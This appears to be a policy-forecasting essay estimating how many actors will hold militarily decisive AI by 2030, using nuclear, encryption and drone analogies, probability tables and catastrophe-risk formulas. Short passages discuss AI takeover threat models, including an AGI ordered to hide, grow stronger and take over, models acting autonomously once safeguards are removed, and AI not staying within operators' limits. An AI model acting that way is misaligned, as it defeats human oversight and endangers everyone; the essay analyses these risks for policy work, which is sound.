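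AI in 2030 will probably be closer to encryption in the 1980s than in the 1990s. In the central case, an attacker still needs about $24 million worth of chips to cause the fixed level of harm. Governments and large companies could afford that, but most individuals couldn't.

Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, although criminals can use it to hide. Banks and online shops needed it too, so American export controls hurt American businesses. Governments would have much stronger reasons to keep control of a model that could black out a country. The encryption case is therefore poor evidence of how hard governments will try to contain such a model.

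### Armed drones, where new suppliers mattered

The United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat in October 2001. Ten years later, only three countries clearly had armed drones: the United States, Britain and Israel. By about 2020 the number was between 20 and 40, depending on how strictly analysts define an armed drone and what evidence they accept. The number had therefore doubled roughly every three years. The number of countries with nuclear weapons took more than half a century to grow from three in 1952 to today's nine.

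Drones spread so quickly partly because new exporters appeared. The United States refused to sell armed drones to most countries, but China and later Turkey were willing. Armed groups didn't need an exporter of military equipment. Islamic State was dropping small explosives from commercial quadcopters in Iraq by late 2016, and Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis in Yemen had all used armed drones by the end of 2023.

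Having a few armed drones is very different from being able to win a war with them. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. Ferguson expects AI to favour major powers, because the largest drone forces will rely on huge data centres, but expects many second-tier powers to gain significant capability too.

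### How AI compares

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Armed drones | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | High | Almost nothing | Low for small drones | Almost nothing for the weights |
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None once computers were cheap | Motors, magnets and batteries | Advanced chips |
| Commercial value | High for reactors, none for bombs | Very high | High for small drones | Very high |
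| Visibility | Tests and large plants are hard to hide | Very low | Moderate | High for large data centres, very low for copied weights |
| Benefit without an attack | Deterrence and prestige | Protection | Surveillance and some deterrence | Economic growth, science and defence |

AI resembles nuclear weapons while someone is trying to get the chips to train a model, and encryption once they have the model. Ferguson thinks governments are unlikely ever to fully control the components of AI weapons, because open-source models, drone designs and chips are already widespread and fairly easy to hide. His argument is convincing for models and designs, but much less so for large clusters of chips.

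AI's commercial value weakens the restraint that kept most countries from building nuclear weapons. Japan could refuse nuclear weapons without giving up nuclear power, because making a bomb required separate work and a deliberate decision. A country that refused capable AI would give up much of the technology's value to medicine, industry and defence. Many governments will therefore acquire a model that could help with an attack, even if they never wanted a weapon.

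Civilian use also makes military preparations harder to see. Inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but a country can use the same model and chips to run a hospital and to attack a power grid, so Miller's finding about nuclear energy probably doesn't carry over to AI. The effect of sanctions may carry over better, since a country that depends on imported chips has a lot to lose.

A country can deter others with nuclear weapons it never uses in war, but deterring them with a cyber capability is harder. Demonstrating an attack reveals the flaw the target needs to fix, and a government can't deter anyone with an attack it keeps secret. Some governments may therefore decide that preparing such attacks isn't worth the effort, while others may prepare them secretly, which would make the count harder to verify.

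### What the comparisons imply for 2030

The central case is a count of actors two years after the first capable model. Two years after the first atomic test, only the United States had the bomb, but that pace is too slow for AI. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, whereas the central estimate of the open-weight lag is eight months. If nuclear history were sped up so that the Soviet Union caught up in eight months, the two-year mark would correspond to 1957, when there were three nuclear states. With a four-month lag, it would correspond to 1970, when there were six.

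The central estimate of five independent states, which assumes no theft or open release, falls within that range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the result depends heavily on the lag. The high estimate of 28 looks much less plausible. Even with a four-month lag and three years to spread, the nuclear comparison gives only about eight. To reach 28, AI would have to spread more like drones did after China began exporting them, but several times faster.

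The drone record also suggests watching for willing suppliers. If the number of capable states doubled every three years, five would become about eight in two years. One developer publishing a capable model could increase the number far more. After such a release, encryption would be the better comparison. Dozens of states could then pass the fixed threshold by the end of 2030, though chip costs would still exclude most small groups.

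The nuclear record suggests that many of those states wouldn't prepare an attack. Of the CIA's eight candidates, two had built weapons within ten years, and India tested a device a year later. If 40 states were able to use a published model and the same share prepared to attack with it, 10 to 15 would do so. That is too low for the example question, which also counts governments that choose not to use their capability. But it doesn't count states that lack the specialists and access needed to carry out an attack, whatever model they have.

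Three cases can't show which pattern AI will follow. Of the three, only nuclear weapons stayed in few hands. If a forecaster started with no view about what share of powerful technologies do so, and treated these cases as a random sample, the share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 75 percent. The sample also isn't random, because analysts tend to choose famous cases that spread in clearly different ways.

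The forecasts are also hard to judge. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) notes that one outcome can't show whether a 70 percent prediction was well judged, and that important events in national security are too rare for easy statistical tests. Forecasters are not independent of one another either. Pelopidas argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* (2011) that American experts and policymakers have long shared a "proliferation paradigm" that shapes how they see the nuclear past and future. If AI forecasters have learned from the same history to expect spread, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

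Even the nuclear forecasts cannot be fully judged yet. SIPRI warns that the non-proliferation regime is weakening, and in May 2026 a third successive review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. If several more countries build nuclear weapons in the 2030s, Kennedy's warning about the spread of the bomb will look mistaken mainly in its timing.

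## Combining the inputs into a range of counts

Kennedy's warning included numbers and dates that people could later check. Hardly anyone has made such a specific forecast about militarily decisive AI. Most published work describes a world where either few or many actors have this capability, without giving a probability for either.

### What others have estimated

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. One actor leads the development of AGI in four of them, and several race in the other four. In "Cold War 2", only the United States and China have AGI, because it stays too expensive for anyone but large companies and states. In "The Wild Frontier", many states, companies and armed groups have AGI, because chips are easy to buy and models spread through open release, theft or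 cheap training. Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the even split does not imply a 50 percent chance of a single leader.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers phases in which neither the United States nor China has AGI, one has it, or both do. That implies a count of zero to two, but only because the report covers no other countries.

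Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger of Western projects is not inevitable and would probably do more harm than good. If a laboratory and its home state count as one actor, merging the American companies wouldn't change the count directly, but it could change how many states steal a model. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract more serious attacks, especially from China. A merger would therefore do more to stop weaker thieves than stronger ones, and it is the weaker thieves that would add to the fixed-level count.

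Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a statistical model to project 14 to 16 AI models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Their forecast limits the number of developers only through an assumption that the largest run will use between 5 and 50 percent of all the computing used each year to train released models. At 50 percent, at most two developers could train at that scale, and at 5 percent, at most 20 could. The projected ranges contain every observed figure for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the statistical model was fitted to data that included those years.

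Forecasting platforms offer little more. The only question found whose answer is a count, *How many companies and governments will create AGI by 2032?*, is on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. It had five traders, and the probabilities of its options added up to 292 percent. Another Manifold question, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, had 18 traders, who gave a 64 percent chance that one superintelligence would become more powerful than any single government before a second existed.

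Metaculus, a larger forecasting site, has questions about who will hold power that drew more forecasters. Its forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI and an 11 percent chance that a government project would. But on *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), 59 forecasters gave only a 6 percent chance. Together these forecasts support counting laboratories with their home states rather than as separate actors. Metaculus also has a question on how many new AI laboratories will become leaders within two years of their founding, but it does not count military actors.

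### The fixed-level sum

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sorts the parties that might seize power with AI into China's ruling party, democracies competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He ranks them by how much they worry him, so his order is weak evidence of who will have the capability. He also separates countries that build frontier models from those that could only seize data centres to run them. That distinction is useful here because the two groups depend on different inputs.

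The tiers below cover 190 states: the United States and China, 30 middle powers and 158 others. Large firms belong in principle in the same tier as the 158 other states, but they don't add to the count in the central case because each counts as part of its home state. The 50 small groups are armed or criminal organisations with a lot of money.

The first table applies if the weights of every capable model stay private. A state "acquires" a model if it trains one, steals one or gets its own copy from an ally. Using a model over a network as a customer doesn't count, so every state that acquires one passes the independence test.

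| Tier | Candidates | Acquire | Run | Use militarily | Independent | Expected actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading states | 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Middle powers | 30 | 11% | 86% | 90% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Other states | 158 | 0.25% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Small groups | 50 | 0% | – | – | – | 0 |
| AI systems | – | – | – | – | – | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **4.8** |

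The 11 percent for middle powers is based on one that trains a model, two that have copies from allies, and two that try to steal one. The other two actors that try to steal a model are in the next tier. The 90 percent chance of military use is an average for all holders. It is probably too low for the two leading states, but raising theirs to 100 percent would add only 0.2 to the expected count.

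The second table applies if someone publishes or leaks the weights.

| Tier | Candidates | Acquire | Run | Use militarily | Independent | Expected actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading states | 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Middle powers | 30 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 20.7 |
| Other states | 158 | 100% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 25.6 |
| Small groups | 50 | 100% | 5% | 60% | 50% | 0.8 |
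| AI systems | – | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **49** |

The shares for middle powers and other states are consistent with the earlier estimates that 40 percent of all states could run a public model and that 70 percent of those would use chips they control. The figures for small groups are rough judgments. The number of AI actors doubles because more people could remove a model's safeguards and let it act on its own.

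### Why the average is misleading

One release would raise every tier below the two leading states at once, so a forecaster can't treat each state's chance of getting a model as independent. Let *p* be the chance that the weights become public:

expected count = *p* × (count with public weights) + (1 − *p*) × (count with private weights)

The earlier 35 percent chance of an open release is too high to use in this formula because it assumed that Chinese developers would match the first capable model in August 2029, but chip controls delay them until January 2030. That leaves 11 months to publish instead of 16. Assuming a developer that hasn't yet published is equally likely to do so in any month, the chance that at least one Chinese developer publishes if Beijing allows it falls from 59 to 46 percent. The 50 percent chance of a ban halves that to 23 percent, and the separate 10 percent chance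 of a release from another country raises the total to about 31 percent. A 5 percent chance of a leak if there is no release brings *p* to 34 percent. The expected count is then 0.34 × 49 + 0.66 × 4.8, or about 20.

With these inputs, the average count is 20, but 20 is one of the least likely results. If the weights stay private, the count will almost certainly be below 10. If they become public, it will almost certainly be above 30. A forecaster who gave each state an independent chance of acquiring a model would get the same average but a 90 percent range of roughly 14 to 26, which excludes both likely outcomes. The standard deviation is about 21 when the states' chances depend on a shared release and about 4 when they are independent.

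A more realistic distribution would put more probability between the two peaks. If the release came in November 2030, many states would have the model but no time to prepare an attack by 31 December. The inputs are also uncertain. If only 15 percent of states could run a public model, for example, a release would produce about 19 capable actors.

Other inputs are also correlated. Kembery describes a "Proliferation" world in which models become smaller, easier to improve after training and easier to train without detection, while more developers publish their models' weights. These changes reinforce one another. A more efficient algorithm makes a model cheaper to train and sometimes cheaper to run, so it may increase both the number of actors able to train a model and the number of states able to use a public one.

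Fast progress could also lead governments to limit the spread. In "The Corked Bottle", another of Pavel and colleagues' futures, an AI accident damages critical infrastructure and frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and allows monitoring of data centres. The United States and China secretly break the treaty, but fewer other actors get AGI. An early disaster could therefore make an open release, a theft or a large chip purchase less likely.

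Defences create a similar link at the last stage. The 90 percent chance of military use could mean that nine in ten holders would succeed, or that there is a 10 percent chance that defences are good enough to stop everyone. If they did stop everyone, the count would be zero even after a release.

### The near-leader sum

The leader passes the near-leader test automatically, so this sum starts at one. The next candidate is China, which Pimpale puts seven months behind the leader. That is just outside the six-month window, so in the central case China has a 40 percent chance of being inside the window at the end of 2030. It has enough chips and an 80 percent chance of turning the model into military force, so it adds 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8) to the sum.

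The third state that trains a model adds only 0.06, because it has a 15 percent chance of keeping up and a 50 percent chance of having enough chips. Two allies with copies add 0.16 if half of those copies are recent enough. Thieves add 0.03 if a quarter of stolen models are recent enough. The total is about 1.6. The chances of having a recent enough model are all rough judgments.

An open release matters much less in this version, because the published model also has to be recent. In the central case, open-weight developers are 13 months behind, including the delay from chip controls, so there is only about a 10 percent chance that a public model is within six months of the leader. If one were, about six other states could run it at the necessary scale, and roughly three of them would have independent control and suitable armed forces. The count would then be 4.2. The average over both possibilities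 is 1.8.

### Which inputs matter most?

The last column of the next table shows how the average fixed-level count changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their central values. The average is 20 when all inputs are at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weights become public | 3% | 34% | 83% | 6 to 41 |
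| States able to run a public model | 15% | 40% | 70% | 10 to 32 |
| First capable model | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 | 7 to 29 |
| States that train their own | 1 | 3 | 20 | 19 to 30 |
| Independent share after a release | 50% | 70% | 90% | 15 to 24 |
| Holders that can use the model militarily | 65% | 90% | 97% | 14 to 21 |
| Allies with their own copies | 0 | 2 | 8 | 19 to 23 |
| Expected new holders through theft | 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 | 19 to 22 |
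| Expected AI actors | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 20 to 21 |

The date of the first capable model affects the count mainly by changing the chance that a capable model's weights are made public. If the first model appeared at the end of 2029, Chinese open-weight developers couldn't match it in time, and that chance would fall to about 8 percent. If it appeared at the end of 2027, they would have almost two years to publish, and the chance would rise to about 50 percent.

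Training and theft look unimportant partly because the average includes outcomes in which any state can download a model. Both matter much more if the weights stay private. The count is then about 5, and it would rise to about 20 if 20 states trained their own model instead of 3, or to about 8 if theft were at its high value.

The gap between first and second place is one of the most important inputs to the near-leader count. Without a recent open release, the count would be about 2.1 if China were certain to be within six months of the leader, and about 1.3 if it were certain to be further behind.

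Changing all the inputs together gives a much wider range.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level: weights stay private | 0.7 | 4.8 | 32 |
| Fixed level: weights become public | 9 | 49 | 127 |
| **Fixed level: average** | **0.9** | **20** | **111** |
| Near-leader: no recent public model | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Near-leader: recent public model | 1.2 | 4.2 | 17 |
| Chance of a recent public model | 0% | 10% | 40% |
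| **Near-leader: average** | **1.0** | **1.8** | **13** |

The high fixed-level count includes about ten armed or criminal groups. The high near-leader count assumes that nearly a third of the other 19 states that train a model keep up with the leader, and that most allied copies and half the stolen ones are recent.

The low and high columns combine all nine inputs at their low or high values, so they are not the ends of a confidence interval. If the inputs were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of being at least as high as its high value, the chance of all nine being that high would be one in a billion. Shared causes make this combination far more likely than that, but still unusual.

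### A forecast in bands

All three cases assume that someone trains a capable model by the end of 2029, which may not happen. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, compared with February 2033 in June. A model could pass the fixed threshold before it was general, for instance by being exceptionally good at cyber attacks, but a forecaster should still leave a substantial chance that nobody has one by the end of 2029.

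The illustrative forecast below gives that possibility 30 percent. It splits the other 70 percent between private and public weights in the central proportions, which puts 46 percent on fewer than ten actors and 24 percent on 30 or more. It then moves six percentage points from each group to the middle band to allow for a late release and mistaken inputs.

| Number of capable actors | Fixed level | Near-leader |
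|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 50% |
| 2 to 9 | 36% | 47% |
| 10 to 29 | 12% | 2% |
| 30 or more | 18% | 1% |

### Common errors

Several mistakes can change the count by more than any reasonable disagreement about the evidence.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting models as actors | The count rises whenever a company releases another model | Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 becomes 81 actors |
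| Counting a laboratory and its state twice | The list includes both OpenAI and the United States | Eight organisations in three states become 11 actors instead of 3 |
| Mixing thresholds | Evidence about keeping up with the leader supports a claim about a fixed level of harm | A forecaster predicts two actors because frontier training is expensive, though old capabilities get cheaper |
| Treating delay as denial | A country removed from the 2030 count is still missing in 2035 | A Chinese developer that needs until June 2031 never returns to the count |
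| Adding routes that overlap | The same state appears as a trainer, a thief and a downloader | A forecaster adds theft to a count that already assumes public weights |
| Treating a shared event as many independent ones | The range is narrow and centres on the average | The forecast is 14 to 26, when the likely results are about 5 and about 49 |

The Manifold question about companies and governments invites double counting, since it doesn't say whether a company's AGI also belongs to its government.

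### What should change the estimate

China's policy on open releases deserves the closest attention. In the central case, there is a 50 percent chance that China stops its developers from publishing a capable model. A credible ban would lower the average fixed-level count from 20 to about 11, and a clear decision to allow publication would raise it to about 28. Early evidence will come from how officials treat licence applications under the proposed export controls, and from whether Chinese laboratories begin withholding weights for months instead of weeks.

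Once someone has published the weights of a capable model, the chance of a release no longer matters. A forecaster should then start from a count of 49 and concentrate on who has the chips. Large sales of AI chips to middle powers would raise the count, particularly if the buyers ran the chips in their own data centres. The same sales would matter less while the weights stayed private, because most buyers would have no capable model to run.

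If a laboratory announces that it has a much stronger model than any it has released, forecasters should expect the first capable model sooner. They should also increase their estimate of the open-weight lag, because public comparisons would have missed part of the leader's advantage. These changes partly offset each other in the fixed-level count, but the near-leader count should fall.

A government takeover of a laboratory would probably improve its security and make publication less likely. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20 percent chance that the American government would take control of an AI company or project before 2029. Such a takeover wouldn't reduce the number of actors, because the laboratory and the United States already count as one actor.

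Evidence about defences is harder to find but could change the estimate a lot. If new models repeatedly failed against power companies that had used AI to repair their systems, a forecaster should lower the chance of military use for every holder, including states that trained their own model. A successful attack on one badly protected company would justify a much smaller increase, since a national blackout would take many such attacks.

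## Turning a count into an estimate of conflict risk

To turn a count into an estimate of risk, a forecaster has to add how likely each actor is to cause a catastrophe. The per-actor hazard, *h*, is the chance that one capable actor starts a catastrophe in a given year. If *N* actors have the same hazard and act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ

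A hazard of 0.1 percent gives these results:

| Capable actors | Yearly risk | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 231 years |
| 30 | 3% | 23 years |
| 300 | 26% | 2.3 years |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses the same two inputs to estimate how long civilisations last once thousands or millions of people can end them. For a civilisation with a million such people to have at least an even chance of surviving a century, each person's chance of ending it must be below about one in 140 million a year.

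Nobody knows the hazard for AI. Nuclear weapons offer a rough comparison. Since 1945, nuclear states have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years without a nuclear war. If each state had a 1 percent chance of starting one each year, the chance of no nuclear war over that time would be under 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would be 61 percent. The record is strong evidence against 1 percent, but it doesn't show whether the annual chance is 0.1 percent or much smaller. It also covers only governments with tight control over their weapons, so it is poor evidence about armed groups.

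A forecaster also has to avoid counting defences twice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a familiar national security formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The count belongs in the threat term, but the fixed-level version of the example question already includes vulnerability and consequence, because an actor qualifies only if it can cause a specified harm despite the defences in place. The hazard should therefore cover only the chance that a capable actor attacks or causes the harm by accident.

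### Single actors and pairs

The formula above suits catastrophes that one party can cause alone, such as a terrorist attack with a pathogen. The risk of a war between two holders depends on the number of pairs, which is *N*(*N* − 1)/2. Three holders form 3 pairs, 30 form 435, and 300 form 44,850. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophic war each year, the yearly risk would be 0.3 percent with 3 holders, 35 percent with 30, and almost 100 percent with 300.

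The pair model exaggerates the danger of a high count because most pairs have no serious quarrel. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, but some of these, such as Britain and France, are unlikely to fight each other. If each of 30 actors had two serious rivals, there would be 30 dangerous pairs and a yearly risk of 3 percent, the same as in the single-actor model. The pair model also gives no risk when only one actor has the capability, though that actor could still attack countries without it.

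### Reckless newcomers

One reckless actor can matter more than all the others together. If 30 actors each have a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent, the total yearly risk is 3 percent. If one of them has a hazard of 5 percent instead, the total rises to 7.7 percent. A higher count makes such an actor more likely. If 2 percent of potential holders are reckless, the chance of at least one is 6 percent among 3 actors, 45 percent among 30 and nearly 100 percent among 300. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds a similar effect in a model of an AI race, where a larger group is more likely to include a team that wins by always ignoring safety.

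Late arrivals may be more reckless because they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end.

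Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, at least after a round in which both players had chosen safely. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the effect was only just statistically significant in one version and not significant in another. They found stronger evidence that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

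Many actors that gain the capability late will also be less dangerous than the leaders. After an open release, the count would include dozens of governments with no enemy they want to attack. A forecaster should therefore assign separate hazard rates to cautious states, hostile states and armed groups.

### Racing, better defences and restraint

Adding a competitor can increase the danger to everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. Each laboratory keeps all the benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. With another rival, each laboratory takes a smaller share of that danger into account and has one more competitor to beat.

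In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. The increase comes entirely from laboratories racing faster, because Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead posed a fixed, independent risk, adding a third laboratory would raise the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 68 percent.

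The percentages illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the real danger, since Gan takes the 75 percent figure from another group's worked example. The laboratories are all in one country, so they would count as a single actor here, but competing states could face the same incentives. If Gan's three laboratories all followed a common rule on pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 6 percent, so an agreement can change the risk far more than adding or removing one actor.

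Better defences reduce the risk over time. Thirty actors, each with a constant 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, would have a 78 percent chance of causing at least one in 50 years. If defences cut every actor's yearly chance by 20 percent each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would never exceed about 14 percent.

Holders might also restrain one another. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack rivals' AI projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could give competitors a reason to cooperate against further spread.

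A higher count reduces the total risk only if each newcomer makes the others much more cautious. When the count rises from 3 to 4, the average hazard per actor has to fall by more than a quarter for the total risk to fall. When it rises from 3 to 30, the average hazard has to fall by more than 90 percent. A fall that large is hard to believe, because deterrence does little to prevent accidents and is harder when an anonymous attack would have 30 suspects.

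### Using an uncertain count

A forecaster who is unsure of the count should calculate the risk for each possible count and then average the risks. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of 3 actors and a 20 percent chance of 300, each actor having a hazard of 0.1 percent:

average risk = 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 25.9% = 5.4%

Calculating the risk from the average count of 62.4 actors gives 6.1 percent, which is too high because each additional actor adds less risk than the one before. When there are already 300 actors, some of the danger from another one falls in years when a catastrophe would have happened anyway.

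Using the average count in the pair model can make the risk estimate much too low. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic war each year, averaging the risk across the possible counts gives 0.9 percent a year, while using the average count of 62.4 actors gives only 0.2 percent. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the count, so the 300-actor case adds far more risk than the average count reflects.

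About 96 percent of the 5.4 percent risk comes from the unlikely case with 300 actors. The central forecast for 2030 is less extreme, with about 5 actors if the weights of capable models stay private and 49 if they become public. At the same hazard, the average yearly risk is 1.9 percent, and 84 percent of it comes from the case with public weights. Preventing a public release would therefore reduce the risk much more than removing one or two actors from the group of 5, unless a low count creates other dangers.

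### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the best-known argument that more actors mean more danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis unproven but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

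The version most relevant to a high count has three premises. One is that some technology will make mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Weapons that are harder to make could also threaten civilisation if each did more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

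But defenders may be able to keep up. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups. Cost also limits the 2030 count, since in the central case few individuals could afford the chips needed to cause the fixed level of harm.

Another premise is that governments can't watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack. This is true today, but Bostrom accepts that constant surveillance could change it. Hanson warns against relying too heavily on governance as the remedy. Constant surveillance might make it safer for many actors to have decisive capability, but it would also make it much easier for a government to suppress its opponents. That is one of the main dangers when only a few actors have the capability.

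The remaining premise is that some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. This is plausible but matters only if the count is very large. If one in a million holders would attack, the chance that at least one would attack is one in 200,000 with five holders and close to 100% with ten million. Even with 49 holders, there would be almost no danger from such people unless they were unusually likely to get the capability.

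Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario is more relevant to a count of two or a few dozen. In it, technology rewards whoever attacks first, so even leaders with ordinary motives might attack because they fear a rival will. This danger fits the pair model.

### Herd's argument about obedient AI

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is the power it gives people and the way it makes dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI escapes control. Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* develops a similar worry into an argument about the number of holders:

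1. The first AGIs will probably follow the orders of the people who control them.
2. Those people probably won't use the first AGI to stop everyone else from building one, because they may lack the means or the nerve.
3. More and more people will therefore control AGIs that can improve themselves.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win, so eventually someone will tell an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over.

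The first step is uncertain, because AISI's tests show that models don't always stay within their operators' limits. But AI that disobeyed its operators would be unlikely to make the world safer. The third step depends on how capability spreads, and chip controls or a ban on open releases could slow that spread.

Readers mostly object to the other two steps. One reader pointed out that these seem to conflict, because if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first holder could have stopped all its rivals. Herd replied that an attack could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so the first holder might put it off. That resolves the contradiction but makes the argument depend on timing, since the prospect of a hard fight must deter the first holder but not a later one.

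Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. A third reader argued that having more holders strengthens deterrence, because an aggressor has to fear all the others. This objection is reasonable for governments that an enemy can identify and punish, but it barely applies to a holder that can hide.

Herd concludes that the world could survive with a handful of government-controlled superintelligences, but not indefinitely. The single-actor formula is consistent with this, although "not indefinitely" could mean a long time. With three holders, a catastrophe becomes as likely as not after 231 years if the hazard is 0.1 percent, and after about 11 years if it is 2 percent.

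### The dangers of a very low count

A lone holder may be more dangerous than any one of several holders because nobody can retaliate against it. It could impose its will on other countries, or a small group could seize control of it and rule permanently. The simple formula leaves out this danger because it gives each actor the same hazard however many actors there are.

Forethought explains why a coup becomes easier when one project controls the best AI. No rival has a similar system to check the project's power, and fewer outside experts could discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others. Checks and balances could help, but the people in charge could ignore them once they had enough power. A forecast that counts laboratories as part of their home state adds one for a country with a single leading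 project and one for a country with several, even though the two can have very different risks of a coup.

The period leading up to a low count may be even more dangerous than the low count itself, because a state about to fall behind may attack while it still can. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought preventive wars for this reason. They also give good reasons to doubt that a state would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike may not stop the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a nuclear war over a research project that looks harmless.

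Those doubts would weaken if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may increase the pressure for preventive action, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

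A forecaster can add this danger to the calculation as a separate term. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance in a given year that one of two leading states gets close to a decisive advantage, and a 5 percent chance that the other then attacks. That adds one percentage point to the yearly risk, five times the 0.2 percent from the single-actor formula.

The gap between actors can matter as much as the number of actors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that weigh the harm from a catastrophe against what they might gain from winning. A state far ahead may pause if it fears a catastrophe enough. If both states fear being overtaken more than a catastrophe, they race.

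Even a mistaken belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win an all-out race. If a state could survive falling behind, it would have less reason to attack before that happened.

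### Is risk lowest with one, two or several?

The answer depends on how dangerous a lone holder is compared with an ordinary one. Let *d* be the yearly chance that a lone holder dominates the world or falls to a coup that leads to permanent dictatorship. If this danger shrinks in proportion to the number of holders, then for small risks:

yearly risk ≈ *Nh* + *d*/*N*

The risk is lowest when *N* is close to the square root of *d*/*h*. The table keeps *h* at 0.1 percent and leaves out preventive attacks.

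| Danger from a lone holder (*d*) | 1 actor | 2 actors | 3 actors | 10 actors | 30 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.2%** | 0.25% | 0.33% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | **0.63%** | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 5.2% | 3.6% | **2.0%** | 3.3% |

No one has measured *d*, so this table can't show which number is safest. It also counts a permanent dictatorship as equal to any other catastrophe, which people may reasonably dispute. If *d* is 1 percent, though, the difference between two and three actors is tiny, while 30 actors are far worse than either. A very high count is best only if a lone holder is hundreds of times as dangerous as an ordinary one, or if holders restrain one another very strongly.

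The two parts of the formula also need different counts, because any actor above the fixed level can start a catastrophe, but mainly those near the leader can resist domination. After an open release, the central estimates for 2030 are 49 actors above the fixed level and about two near the leader. With *h* at 0.1 percent and *d* at 1 percent, the yearly risk is about 5 percent from the spread of capability and another 0.5 percent from domination. The 49 actors might reduce the risk of domination by threatening to retaliate, but the world could still face the dangers of a high count and a low count at once.

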